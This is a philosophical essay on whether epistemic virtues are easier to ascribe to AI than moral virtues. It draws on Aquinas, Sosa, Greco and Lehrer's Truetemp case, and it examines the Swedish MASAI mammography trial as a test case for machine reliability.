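# Whether epistemic virtues are easier to ascribe to AI than moral virtues

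## Two kinds of virtue, and why machines are said to come closer to one

A virtue is a stable disposition that makes its bearer excellent in some respect. Philosophers since Aristotle have divided virtues into moral and epistemic ones, the latter often called intellectual virtues. A moral virtue, such as kindness or justice, is an excellence in acting and feeling well towards others and oneself. An epistemic virtue is an excellence in gaining true belief, knowledge or understanding, and examples range from sharp eyesight to open-mindedness.

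Virtues were long ascribed only to human beings, but since the 1990s some philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether artificial systems could have them too. Some of them suspect that the answer depends on the kind of virtue. A program can sort most X-ray images correctly without wanting or feeling anything, but it is much less clear that anything could be kind without wants or feelings. This contrast motivates the asymmetry claim, which holds that epistemic virtues are easier to ascribe to AI than moral virtues. Critics answer that an inquirer who does not care about truth has no epistemic virtue either, however often she is right.

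### Where the line runs

There is more than one way to distinguish moral from epistemic virtues. *Virtues for AI* (Ohlhorst 2024) distinguishes them by domain, meaning the kind of value they serve. Epistemic virtues serve values such as knowledge and discovery, and moral virtues serve moral values. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, distinguished them by the part of the mind they perfect. In his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 58. The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*), intellectual virtues perfect reason, while moral virtues perfect the appetite, his word for the power of wanting and choosing. Both methods give the same result in easy cases, classifying a gift for mathematics as epistemic and justice as moral.

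Most people would call honesty a leading moral virtue. Yet the philosopher Jason Kawall, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* summarises, counts honesty and integrity as other-regarding intellectual virtues, since they help other people gain knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise lists truthfulness under "epistemically virtuous behavior", alongside intellectual humility. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, also treats fairness as an intellectual virtue, one in which AI could gain an advantage over humans. Some of the dispute about machines is therefore about how to classify traits. A writer who counts honesty and fairness as epistemic virtues adds two traits to the category where machines supposedly do well, without having examined any machine.

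### Being reliable and being responsible

Philosophers disagree more sharply over what an epistemic virtue is in the first place.

Virtue reliabilism is the view that an epistemic virtue is an ability that reliably yields true beliefs, whatever its bearer wants. A woman with perfect pitch, for example, can tell which note a car horn sounds even if she doesn't care which note it is and has no idea how she does it. Ernest Sosa brought this conception into modern epistemology in a 1980 paper, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives his more careful definition. A person has an intellectual virtue relative to an environment E if, because of her inner nature, she would mostly attain the truth and avoid error in a field of propositions F under conditions C. For perfect pitch, F is the names of musical notes, and C includes healthy ears and a sound long enough to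 catch. A person can have such a virtue and still make some mistakes within F, and she may be unreliable outside it.

Responsibilism about virtue is the view that an epistemic virtue is a character trait that includes a motivation for truth, or valuing truth for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. For example, a man hears a damaging rumour about a colleague and, because he wants to know whether it is true, asks someone who was there before he believes it or passes it on. His intellectual carefulness is a virtue of this sort. Lorraine Code, an early responsibilist, wrote in 1987 that intellectually virtuous people value knowing how things really are. Linda Zagzebski later held that virtue also requires success in reaching the end at which the good motive aims.

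The two camps also differ in whether the traits they count as virtues make their owner a better person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being fair-minded and thorough makes someone a better person in an intellectual way, whereas having good eyesight does not make anyone a better person.

Reliabilism goes with externalism, the view that a belief or ability can be good for reasons its bearer is not aware of. The woman with perfect pitch cannot say what makes her judgement trustworthy, and externalists think she doesn't need to. Internalists find this unsatisfying because they think a justified believer must have access to a good reason for her belief. The dispute is unsettled, and reliabilism's promise depends on how it is resolved.

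Many philosophers now see no need to choose between the camps. The Stanford entry reports the criticism that arguing over which virtues are the "real" ones is pointless, since good memory and open-mindedness are both ways of excelling. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* (2023), the abstract of a talk, reconciles the camps more neatly by defining reliabilist virtues as excellences of fast, automatic thinking and responsibilist virtues as excellences of slow, controlled thinking. On this proposal, a competent AI would need both kinds, as a person does. But a convinced responsibilist would not accept this definition of her virtues, because it covers excellent control over one's own reasoning and leaves out valuing truth for its own sake.

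### The argument for the asymmetry

Put together from the points that various writers make, the argument runs as follows.

1. An examiner can measure how truth-conducive a system is, that is, how far it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. Epistemic virtue is externalist: a system can have such a virtue without being aware of what makes it good.
3. Epistemic virtue requires no feeling.
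4. Moral virtue fails on all three counts. No examiner can read it off a score, its bearer must know what she is doing and choose it, and she must have the right feelings.

The conclusion is the asymmetry claim. Each later case tests one of these premises.

Ohlhorst gives the clearest support for the first premise. He writes that "reliabilist models are the easiest to implement in AI systems", partly because "reliability is a simple benchmark to evaluate". In the simplest case, an engineer can score it by counting true statements. His other reason concerns agency. A responsibilist virtue, as he understands it, belongs to an agent who weighs reasons before deciding, and AI systems are so remote from human agency that many philosophers would refuse to call them agents. A reliabilist virtue is an ability, which doesn't require that kind of agent.

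Counting requires a decision about what to count. Suppose two programs face the same hundred questions. One answers them all and gets 85 right and 15 wrong. The other declines forty and gets 57 right and 3 wrong. By the share of answers that are true, the cautious program does better, 95 per cent to 85. But in Sosa's short formula, an intellectual virtue is a quality that helps to maximise one's surplus of truth over error, and by that standard the bold program does better, 70 to 54. Both measures are easy to compute, but computing them doesn't settle which one an examiner should care about.

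A test score also holds only for the field and conditions of the test. Ohlhorst's example is IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer from clinical data. He suggests that such a system may return arbitrary results if given black and white photographs of the Teletubbies, because it is not sensitive to its own limits. This does not refute the first premise, because Sosa's definition already ties each virtue to a field and a set of conditions. A diagnostic system could have a virtue for radiographs and none for other images. But it does mean that the easily measured virtue is narrow. Ohlhorst concludes that such a system could not be an autonomous epistemic agent.

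Some reliabilists hold views that weaken the second premise. Sosa later held that reliable belief of the kind just described amounts only to "animal knowledge", and that reflective, properly human knowledge also takes a perspective on what one knows. John Greco, another leading reliabilist, went further by giving motivation a role. In his account of knowledge, a believer must form her belief through dispositions that she shows when she is motivated to believe the truth, and he stipulates that any exercise of intellectual virtue involves such dispositions. Someone who wants to keep the second premise in full strength has to adopt the plainest version of reliabilism, on which only getting things right in the relevant field counts.

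Tabaczek (2024) supports the third premise in *Virtuous AI?*, writing as a follower of Aristotle and Aquinas. He starts with a deliberately minimal definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, which makes the agent more perfect. Machines might satisfy this definition. He imagines a text-correcting program that at first checks words against a general dictionary, then learns to recognise words outside the dictionary or the patterns of irregular verbs. The program has acquired a disposition through repeated action, and the disposition improves its work. Tabaczek then considers the common objection that computers have no emotions. He writes that this might not be a problem for intellectual virtues, because emotion may not be indispensable to rational thought. It is a serious problem for moral virtues, since Aquinas thought that they necessarily involve the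 passions.

That is about as close as anyone comes to stating the asymmetry claim outright, but Tabaczek is not optimistic about epistemic virtues in AI. Aquinas recognised three virtues of the theoretical intellect: understanding (the grasp of first principles), science (the drawing of correct conclusions from them) and wisdom (the consideration of the highest causes). Tabaczek doubts that AI can have understanding or wisdom. Science, which looks most like what a computer does, depends on the other two. On his reading, a machine's lack of feeling does not prevent it from having the intellectual virtues, but there may be another obstacle.

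The fourth premise depends heavily on how one defines moral virtue. Anyone who follows Aristotle will find it plausible that a kind person must have the right feelings as well as act rightly. But on an outcome account, a moral virtue is a trait that regularly produces good results, whatever the motive, so an examiner can look for it by counting those results.

### Aquinas on ability and its use

Premises 2 and 3 have a medieval precedent in Aquinas. In New Advent's *Question 57. The intellectual virtues*, he says that a habit, meaning a settled disposition, can be called a virtue for two reasons. It may confer an aptness for doing something good, or it may confer both that aptness and its right use. Another translation, *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, uses "facility" for acting well, which is perhaps clearer. Theoretical knowledge confers only the facility. A man who knows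 geometry can consider geometrical truths, but the knowledge does not incline him to do so. For that he needs his will, which a moral virtue such as justice perfects.

Aquinas says it does not matter whether a geometrician is cheerful or angry, as long as he proves his theorem. Likewise, people praise a craftsman for the quality of his work, not for the will with which he did it. A craftsman who spoils a piece on purpose gets more credit as a craftsman than one who spoils it by accident, because the first could have done it properly. But with prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about how to act, deliberate error is worse than accidental error.

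From this Aquinas concludes that "Other intellectual virtues can, but prudence cannot, be without moral virtue" (New Advent translation). Prudence needs moral virtue because it reasons from ends, as geometry reasons from axioms, and a person with corrupt desires will start from the wrong ends. Someone in the grip of a passion may know the general rule that he should do no evil and still see what he desires as good. Moral virtue, in turn, can exist without wisdom, science or art, but not without prudence and understanding, since good choice needs good judgement about means.

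Much in Aquinas helps a defender of the asymmetry claim. He separates being able from being willing, puts most intellectual virtue on the side of being able, and says that the state of the appetite is irrelevant to it. But he is an awkward ally because his standard for the intellectual virtues is far stricter than Sosa's. In New Advent's text of Question 57, he denies that opinion is an intellectual virtue because opinion can be false, and he reserves the name for habits by which one tells the truth and never a falsehood. A system that is right nine times in ten does not meet that standard.

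The other reason is that Aquinas mentions artefacts only in passing and does not credit them with virtues of their own. He says that art is in the maker, and the good of art is in the thing made. He adds that one might require a knife to carve well if it were proper to such things to act rather than be acted on, but they have no dominion over their actions. When a knife cuts well, the credit belongs to the cutler. Anyone who applies his division of the virtues to machines has to explain, without help from *Question 57*, why a trained program can have virtues of its own when a knife cannot.

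Responsibilists reply that intellectual virtue includes a motivation for truth, just as kindness includes a concern for other people, so a machine without motives has neither virtue. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), following the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard, concludes that people cannot offload humility, conscientiousness and tenacity onto technology, because these virtues take motivation, effort and reflection.

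### What "easier" could mean

The asymmetry claim contains a comparative, and writers on the subject use it in at least three ways.

A virtue may be easier to ascribe to machines because machines themselves can more easily meet its conditions. If an epistemic virtue requires only a reliable ability, while a moral virtue requires an ability together with feeling and choice, then a machine has fewer conditions to meet for the epistemic virtue.

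Alternatively, the conditions for epistemic virtues may be easier to check than those for moral virtues, even if they are no easier to meet. An examiner with an answer key can quickly find out how often a program is right, but she has no comparable key for sincerity. Aquinas's standard of never asserting a falsehood is very hard to meet, yet it is easy to check, at least in arithmetic, because a single wrong sum shows that a system has failed it. Conversely, a machine might have some state that amounts to concern for others while no one knows how to detect it.

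Finally, people may be *more willing to ascribe* one virtue to machines than another. They may well find it natural to call a talking machine kind and odd to call it wise, or the other way round. A survey could settle whether this is so, but not whether the machines deserve to be described that way.

The first premise concerns how easy it is to check whether a machine meets the conditions for a virtue, while the second and third concern how easy it is for a machine to meet them. None concerns whether people will grant that it has the virtue, although ascribing is something people do. Ohlhorst's remark combines checking and meeting, since "easiest to implement" is about meeting the conditions and "a simple benchmark" is about checking them. He has a separate reason for each, so this does no harm in his paper. But it is a mistake to conclude that machines have more epistemic virtue because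 it is easier to check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives some reason for caution here. Its survey of efforts to train honesty and truthfulness into AI systems credits developers with notable progress but, citing a 2024 work, describes the behaviour of the best models as still "somewhat limited and brittle". Testers can only discover that a trait is brittle if they can test for it, so these virtues may be fairly easy to check and still not easy for machines to attain.

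### Two accounts, two kinds of virtue

Ohlhorst's own system for classifying virtues shows where the comparison tends to go wrong. He sorts them by domain, norm and mode. The domain is moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical. The norm is the source of the excellence, and he finds six candidates in the literature: the familiar virtues taken as basic, the example of an admirable person, the good working of the bearer's own capacities, an outside value such as truth, the bearer's flourishing, and the harmony of a community. The mode is reliabilist or responsibilist. This distinction began in epistemology, but he applies it to every domain, so moral virtues can be reliabilist as well as responsibilist. He classes the philosopher Julia Driver's account of moral virtue as reliabilist because, on her account, all that matters is whether a trait produces good results.

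That makes forty-eight slots, and most stay empty when Ohlhorst sorts existing proposals for artificial virtues into them. Every responsibilist proposal he lists is for a moral virtue. On the epistemic side he lists only three works, all reliabilist, and he regards just one of them, a proposal for a virtue of inventiveness, as properly epistemic. If the asymmetry claim is right, the field has worked mostly on the harder problem. That isn't evidence against the claim, because researchers who worry about what machines will do to people have good reason to begin with morality, however hard it is.

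Two of his domains and both of his modes are enough here. Combining each domain with the reliabilist ("success-based") and responsibilist ("motive-based") modes gives four categories.

| | Epistemic virtue | Moral virtue |
|---|---|---|
| **Success-based account** | An ability that reliably yields true beliefs, whatever its bearer wants (reliabilism). Example: perfect pitch. | A trait that regularly produces good results, whatever the motive (the outcome account). Example: a nurse's habit of double-checking doses, which keeps patients safe even if she does it from fear of her supervisor. |
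| **Motive-based account** | A trait of character that includes a motivation for truth (responsibilism). Example: the carefulness of a man who checks a rumour because he wants to know. | A trait of acting and feeling well out of good motives. Example: the kindness of someone who visits a sick friend because she cares how the friend is. |

The first three of the four premises describe the upper left box, epistemic virtue as a reliabilist sees it, which requires reliable output but no awareness or feeling. The fourth premise, which concerns choosing and feeling, describes the lower right box. The argument therefore changes both the kind of virtue and the kind of account, but attributes the whole difference to the kind of virtue. Comparing the boxes on the other diagonal could reverse the conclusion. If curiosity is understood as a love of truth, and kindness as a habit of leaving people better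 off, one could argue by much the same steps that moral virtues are easier to ascribe to AI.

In his sentence about benchmarks, Ohlhorst calls reliabilist models the easiest to implement. He is discussing epistemic virtue as a case study, and he is comparing these models with responsibilist models of epistemic virtue. This is a reason to think that reliabilist epistemic virtues are easier to implement than responsibilist ones, but he doesn't say there whether epistemic virtues are easier than moral ones. Van Eyghen's claim that AI algorithms can probably exceed humans in some intellectual virtues depends on understanding those virtues functionally, as behaviour similar to that of virtuous humans. He still expects humans to keep a lasting edge in creativity and intellectual autonomy. Moral philosophers can also use a functional account, and a fair comparison would have to let them.

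Comparing across rows is not a mistake if one can show that the two kinds of virtue call for different accounts. Aquinas thought that they did. For him the good of the intellect is truth, which a geometrician reaches or fails to reach whatever his mood, while moral virtue perfects the appetite itself, so a good deed done with the wrong will lacks what the virtue is supposed to supply. If he is right, only the upper left and lower right boxes describe genuine virtues, and the diagonal is the proper comparison. Responsibilists deny that the upper left box holds virtues in the full sense, and defenders of the outcome account see no need for the lower right box's demand for good motives. A supporter of the asymmetry claim has to answer both. In practice, many of the considerations in its favour, such as that reliability is easy to score or that thinking can do without emotion, do not explain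 why morality should be judged by motive and inquiry by success.

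## A mammogram-reading program that is usually right

Reading mammograms may be the most favourable case for the asymmetry claim. The task is narrow, a biopsy can settle whether a suspicion of cancer was correct, and the reader's mood and motives seem irrelevant. If a reliabilist can credit any machine with an epistemic virtue, she should be able to credit a mammogram-reading program with one.

### What the Swedish trial found

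The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is usual in European screening. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the researchers told them to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

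Radiologists can err by recalling a woman who has no cancer for further tests, or by sending home a woman who has one. To estimate how often they missed a cancer, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years. Some of these grow quickly and may not have been visible at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

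| | Radiologists with the program (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without it (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom nobody recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

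Radiologists with the program found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the extra cancers, but it could explain the drop in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with the program was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a large fall to a modest rise. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support would not make this rate more than 20 per cent worse, and they did. The phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline somewhat overstates the result.

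A correct reading can be an epistemic success without benefiting anyone. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have caused trouble, and finding those can lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade cases, which is fairly reassuring.

### Whose ability was it?

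Every figure in the middle column describes radiologists working with a program. The trial had no third group in which the program read alone, and in the group that used the program, radiologists made every decision to recall a woman.

The radiologists often declined to follow the program. It put 7.2 per cent of the examinations in the highest risk group, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of the women. It also flagged the riskiest 1.2 per cent as extra-high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues take this to show the importance of radiologists having the final say.

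The program's risk score is a ranking, so it would be unfair to conclude that the program was usually wrong. It is set to put roughly a tenth of all examinations in each of ten score groups, however many women have cancer. The AI group had 420 cancers, including interval cancers, while 3,800 examinations scored 10. Even if every woman with cancer had scored 10, almost nine in ten of those scores would have gone to women without cancer. A score of 10 is therefore usually false if read as a claim that the woman has cancer, but it may be sound as advice that her images deserve a second reader. This complicates matters for reliabilists, who define epistemic virtue by true beliefs, because the program produces a number and a radiologist forms the belief.

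Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the radiologists. The increase in detection was 20 per cent after the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to reading with the program and learned to trust it more.

Other trials come closer to testing a program on its own. According to France's Institut national du cancer, researchers applied two procedures in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In one, examinations that the AI system classified as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that this reduced radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent. In Britain, researchers are enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil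 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). If a program clears a woman whose mammogram no radiologist has read, it is much more natural to say that the judgement was the program's.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa's later account of competence, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a way to ask what it would take for the ability to belong to the program. He assesses beliefs the way one assesses an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target *because* of that skill. A clumsy shot can hit by luck, and so can a skilful one, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The skilful shot is then accurate and adroit but not apt.

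The target of a belief is truth, so an accurate belief is a true one, an adroit belief manifests intellectual competence, and an apt belief is true because the believer was competent. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. A competence is a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success highly likely when she tries in appropriately normal conditions. An archer is still competent when she is asleep or misses in a storm.

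In MASAI, the program gave one woman a risk score of 10 and circled a small mass on her image. She turned out to have an invasive tumour 5 millimetres across, so the score and the mark were accurate. They were also adroit if they came from features of tumours that the program had learned to pick out. But if a hospital had printed a small label on the images of women its doctors already suspected of having cancer, a program could have learned to respond to the label instead. It would do very well on that hospital's images, but its successes would manifest a competence at spotting labels. Counting its correct answers would not reveal this until someone tested it on images without labels.

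The radiologist's belief about this woman was also true. If she noticed the mass before she switched on the marks, her belief was apt in the ordinary way. If she noticed it only because of the mark, her success depended on the program's competence as well as her own. Sosa allows that an individual may deserve only partial credit for a success. In a touchdown pass, he says, the quarterback's competence shows, but the team's shows more fully.

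### Trying, believing and owning

A disposition to succeed when one tries seems to require trying, and it is not obvious that a program tries to do anything. But Sosa applies his model to unintentional performances too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the heartbeat as an example. A heart has an aim, although it intends nothing. If so, a program that engineers have built to pick out tumours can have an aim as well. Its aim comes from the engineers, but a heart's aim comes from natural selection and still counts as an aim. The program therefore meets Sosa's more lenient standard for trying. It fits less well with his later, more complicated model, which considers how an agent assesses its own risk of failure and decides when to perform, because a program that scores every image it receives makes no such decision.

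Engineers could narrow this gap. Sosa also recognises auxiliary competences, which put a person's reliable abilities in a position to work well. Ohlhorst thinks these are much easier to build than a full responsibilist character. His example is a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. A modest equivalent for mammograms would be a step that rejects blurred images before the program scores them.

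Belief is harder to find in the program. In MASAI, the score functioned partly as a belief does, since it determined whether one radiologist or two would look at the images. But a radiologist who believes a woman has cancer also expects the biopsy to confirm it, would not tell the woman she is healthy, and will reconsider if the biopsy finds nothing. A risk score has no such connections to other states. One could call it a belief in a very thin sense, or say that it resembles one.

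Ownership is the easiest condition to meet. Sosa requires a competence to have its basis in the agent. The program's competence is based in a large set of numbers that training has fixed, which are as much a part of the program as an archer's skill is a part of her. But a knife meets this condition too, since its sharpness is in the blade.

### Greco and the question of credit

John Greco understands knowledge as success through ability, for which the knower deserves credit. A person knows something if she believes the truth because of her own ability, and Greco holds that what counts as the explanation varies with context. If a tiger wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building and the residents panic, people will say that the tiger caused the panic. The residents' fear of tigers was just as necessary, but nobody mentions it because it is normal. The same may happen in screening.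 While AI support is new, people will tend to point to the program to explain the 76 extra cancers detected. Once every clinic has such a program, they may point to the radiologists to explain a clinic's unusually good results. On Greco's view, the credit could shift in this way without any change in what the program or the radiologists can do.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to the idea that knowing something means deserving credit for getting it right. In her example, a visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by for directions to a famous tower and learns where it is. Lackey thinks he now knows this, although the passer-by's ability explains nearly all of his success. Greco answers that several people can deserve credit for a cooperative success, provided each one's efforts and abilities are involved in the right way. A radiologist who accepts a mark on an image is in a similar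 position to the visitor, except that she can also examine the image herself.

If the program takes the passer-by's place, its abilities are certainly involved, but it is doubtful whether it makes any effort. Greco later explained the passing on of knowledge as joint action, in which a speaker and a hearer each do their part. A program can fill a role in a procedure, but doing one's part with someone requires more than that. Greco also requires a motivation to believe the truth, which would exclude most existing programs, however accurate they are. Wayne Riggs, another virtue epistemologist, draws a distinction that suits machines better, between being praiseworthy for a true belief and merely having it attributable to oneself. He holds that knowledge requires only the latter. A correct reading might be attributable to a program in this sense, even if it would be silly to praise the program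 for it.

Linda Zagzebski doubts that a reliable source makes a true belief any better. A good cup of coffee, she points out, is no better for having come from a reliable coffee machine. If the same goes for true beliefs, then whatever makes knowledge especially valuable must come from the knower. Patients still have a reason to prefer a reliable program, because they don't yet know whether a particular reading is right, and the program's record is evidence about that. But a café owner wants a reliable coffee machine for the same reason, and nobody infers from this that the machine has virtues of character.

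### Mr Truetemp

The American epistemologist Keith Lehrer invented a case in his *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) that bears on what a reliable device lacks. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in a man called Mr Truetemp without telling him, and connects it to a device that produces thoughts. Truetemp now regularly has correct thoughts about the temperature. He has no idea why they occur to him, and he accepts them without reflecting on or checking them. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether he knows this.

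Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no reason to think that his information is correct, even though it is. This is a problem for the simplest form of reliabilism, which requires only a stable disposition, located in his head, that yields true beliefs in normal conditions. Truetemp has that. An externalist can still say that Truetemp knows the temperature but doesn't know that he knows it, though many people find this hard to accept.

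If the thermometer in Truetemp's head were hung on a wall instead, it would be just as accurate, but no one would say that it knows the temperature. The wall thermometer has no beliefs, Truetemp has beliefs but no grounds for trusting them, and an ordinary person who has looked at a thermometer has both. The mammogram program is closer to the wall thermometer than to Truetemp, unless a risk score counts as a belief. The radiologist is better off than either, because she can inspect the image herself and, since the MASAI trial, has good evidence about what happens when radiologists rely on the program.

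Some philosophers would say Truetemp's problem is that the implant isn't properly part of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Mark Alfano and Joshua Skorburg on extended virtues, which suggests that a device can become part of a person's abilities if the two are suitably integrated. On this view, a radiologist who has read thousands of images with the program and has a feel for when it goes wrong may have extended her own ability. The virtue would then belong to her, and the program would be part of it.

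If Truetemp instead spent a month comparing his thoughts with weather reports, he would have grounds for trusting them, and Lehrer's objection would be much weaker. Engineers could do something similar for a program by feeding biopsy results back into it, so that it keeps a record of its errors on each type of image and attaches a warning where the record is poor. It would then have, in functional terms, a perspective on its own reliability. So even if Lehrer is right that reliability without such a perspective is not enough, it doesn't follow that a machine must be conscious to have one. The second premise of the argument for the asymmetry would need amending, but the asymmetry claim might survive.

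A defender of the claim can say that Truetemp is a case about knowledge, and that she is interested only in virtue. Perhaps Truetemp's implant gives him an excellent ability without giving him knowledge. But then the thermometer on the wall, which is just as accurate, seems to have the same excellence.

### Virtue by function, and the virtues of a knife

Van Eyghen avoids the question of what programs really believe and asks instead whether algorithms can have beliefs and virtues if both are defined by function. For reliabilist virtues, his answer is a straightforward yes. Algorithms have abilities that increase their surplus of truth over error, and they can exercise these abilities well or badly. A badly trained algorithm classifies badly, and even a well-trained one does poorly in the wrong circumstances.

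He also argues that algorithms have an advantage in vision. People see sharply only in a small central part of the visual field, so they have to move their eyes from spot to spot, and large, colourful or upsetting things attract their gaze whether or not they matter. An image-recognition algorithm converts the entire picture into numbers and can process all of it. Algorithms do respond to irrelevant features, but Van Eyghen says engineers can correct this. His example is a comparison of several algorithms on pictures of chihuahuas and muffins, which look alike because both can show three dark spots on a brown background. Some algorithms confused them and others did not. This is weak evidence that training can remove such errors, since the comparison was between different algorithms, not one algorithm before and after correction. His general point about attention is more convincing, and it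 applies well to mammograms, where a tired radiologist can overlook a small mass at the edge of an image.

Van Eyghen admits that his functional standard, resemblance to virtuous human behaviour, is vague because it leaves open how much resemblance is enough. The standard also fits awkwardly with his argument that algorithms do better than people at vision partly because they process images differently. And a thermometer behaves much like someone with a perfect sense of temperature, at least if one asks only about the temperature. He leaves room for critics to reply that a functional definition misses what virtue is.

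Ohlhorst is more modest. He says that the virtues of programs that generate text and pictures are more like those of a knife than those of a knight. They serve particular purposes in particular contexts, and the programs cannot develop them on their own. This also seems true of a mammogram program. But unlike a knife, a mammogram program can be right or wrong, as when it rates a scan as low risk. That is a good reason to call its excellence epistemic, but a weaker reason to call it a virtue, because a thermometer can also be right or wrong.

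A reliabilist can accept this result and say that the thermometer's epistemic virtue is very small, the mammogram program's is much more impressive, and they differ only in degree. This position is consistent, and it makes the epistemic half of the asymmetry claim true. But it also makes that half less interesting, because machines would have had epistemic virtues for centuries before computers existed.

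### How reliable is it, and at what?

Even on this generous view, someone has to establish that the program is reliable, which is a matter of measurement according to the argument's first premise. In an invented example, a program reads 1,000 scans at each of two clinics and is right about 950 at the first and 620 at the second. The first clinic has only new X-ray machines, while the second took 200 of its scans on a new machine and 800 on an old one.

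| Domain | Scans | Read correctly | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Second clinic | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| Both clinics | 2,000 | 1,570 | 78.5% |
| New machines, both clinics | 1,200 | 1,140 | 95% |
| Old machine | 800 | 430 | about 54% |

All five figures are correct. The program's reliability depends on whether its ability is to read mammograms, to read mammograms at the first clinic, or to read mammograms from new machines. The combined figure for the two clinics also depends on how many scans each one contributes. If the first clinic sent nine times as many scans as the second, the combined reliability would be 91.7 per cent, although the program would be no better at reading any individual scan.

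Philosophers call this the generality problem. John Pollock raised it in 1984 against process reliabilism, the older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Any method of forming a belief can be described in indefinitely many ways, some of which pick out a reliable type of process and others an unreliable one. Zagzebski and the reliabilist Alvin Goldman both recognise that virtue epistemology has its own version of the problem. For example, the virtue could be open-mindedness, or open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood. Zagzebski thinks we should choose between such descriptions empirically, with a preference for broad traits. That would favour 78.5 per cent here, which is the least useful figure for any actual patient, since a woman at the second clinic will want to know which machine took her scan.

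Sosa's definitions make the choice of field and conditions explicit but don't settle it. On his account, a competence has to work in "appropriately normal" conditions. People roughly agree that for human eyesight these are daylight, a moderate distance and no fog. There is no comparable agreement for a program finished last year, so the old X-ray machine may count as an abnormal condition, like fog, or as an ordinary part of the job.

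The choice of field can matter more than the program's quality. In MASAI, the radiologists with the program made 772 false alarms, and 82 women had interval cancers. If each of these counts as an error, the radiologists were right about 98.4 per cent of the women. A program that called every scan normal would have been wrong only about the 420 women with cancer, and so right about 99.2 per cent. This useless program scores higher on both the share of correct answers and the surplus of truth over error, yet it is wrong about every woman who has cancer. No one would credit it with competence at reading mammograms, but that refusal depends on a judgement about which cases matter, and an examiner has to make that judgement before counting.

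Hernström and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results that are a real example of the same difficulty. They tested one AI system with one make of X-ray machine, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women by international standards. Their figures are solid for that domain but don't support a precise figure for a clinic in another country with other machines.

None of this makes the first premise false. Once an examiner has fixed the domain and decided how to weigh the errors, measuring reliability is straightforward, and MASAI is a good example of how to do it. Those two decisions are not measurements, and people with different interests can reasonably make them differently. But moral virtues have the same problem. If someone is kind to her friends and cold to strangers, it is just as unclear whether she is a kind person. The generality problem therefore shows that reliability is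 harder to measure than the premise suggests, but not that it is as hard to measure as kindness.

### Fulfilling a function

One way to define the domain is to ask what the program is for. In a 2023 proposal that Ohlhorst discusses, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it fulfils its function. They deny that its trustworthiness could rest on responsibilist virtues. A system's function can come from the purpose people designed it for or from its history of successful use. As Ohlhorst notes, this sounds like a reliabilist account of virtue. It also helps with the question of trying, since a thing can have a function without intending anything.

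In the example of the two clinics, the maker may have designed the program for new X-ray machines only. Its function is then to read scans from those machines, it reads 95 per cent of them correctly, and the second clinic has been using it for the wrong job. This verdict seems sensible, but it gives the maker much power over the answer. A company that had promised a program for all mammograms could rewrite its description after the bad results came in, and the program would then count as trustworthy without having improved.

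J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that functions of this kind are narrow, so fulfilling one doesn't make a system trustworthy in general. A patient normally trusts a doctor with more than a single task, and expects her to notice an unusual mole while examining a knee, or to admit that a case is beyond her. Ohlhorst accepts the objection and concludes that the trustworthiness of existing AI systems is at most domain-specific. He would limit epistemic trust to systems whose function is to represent how things are. That restriction is needed because a program can fulfil a function that has little to do with truth. For example, software meant to keep a health service's recalls below a fixed number could do so perfectly by ignoring tumours.

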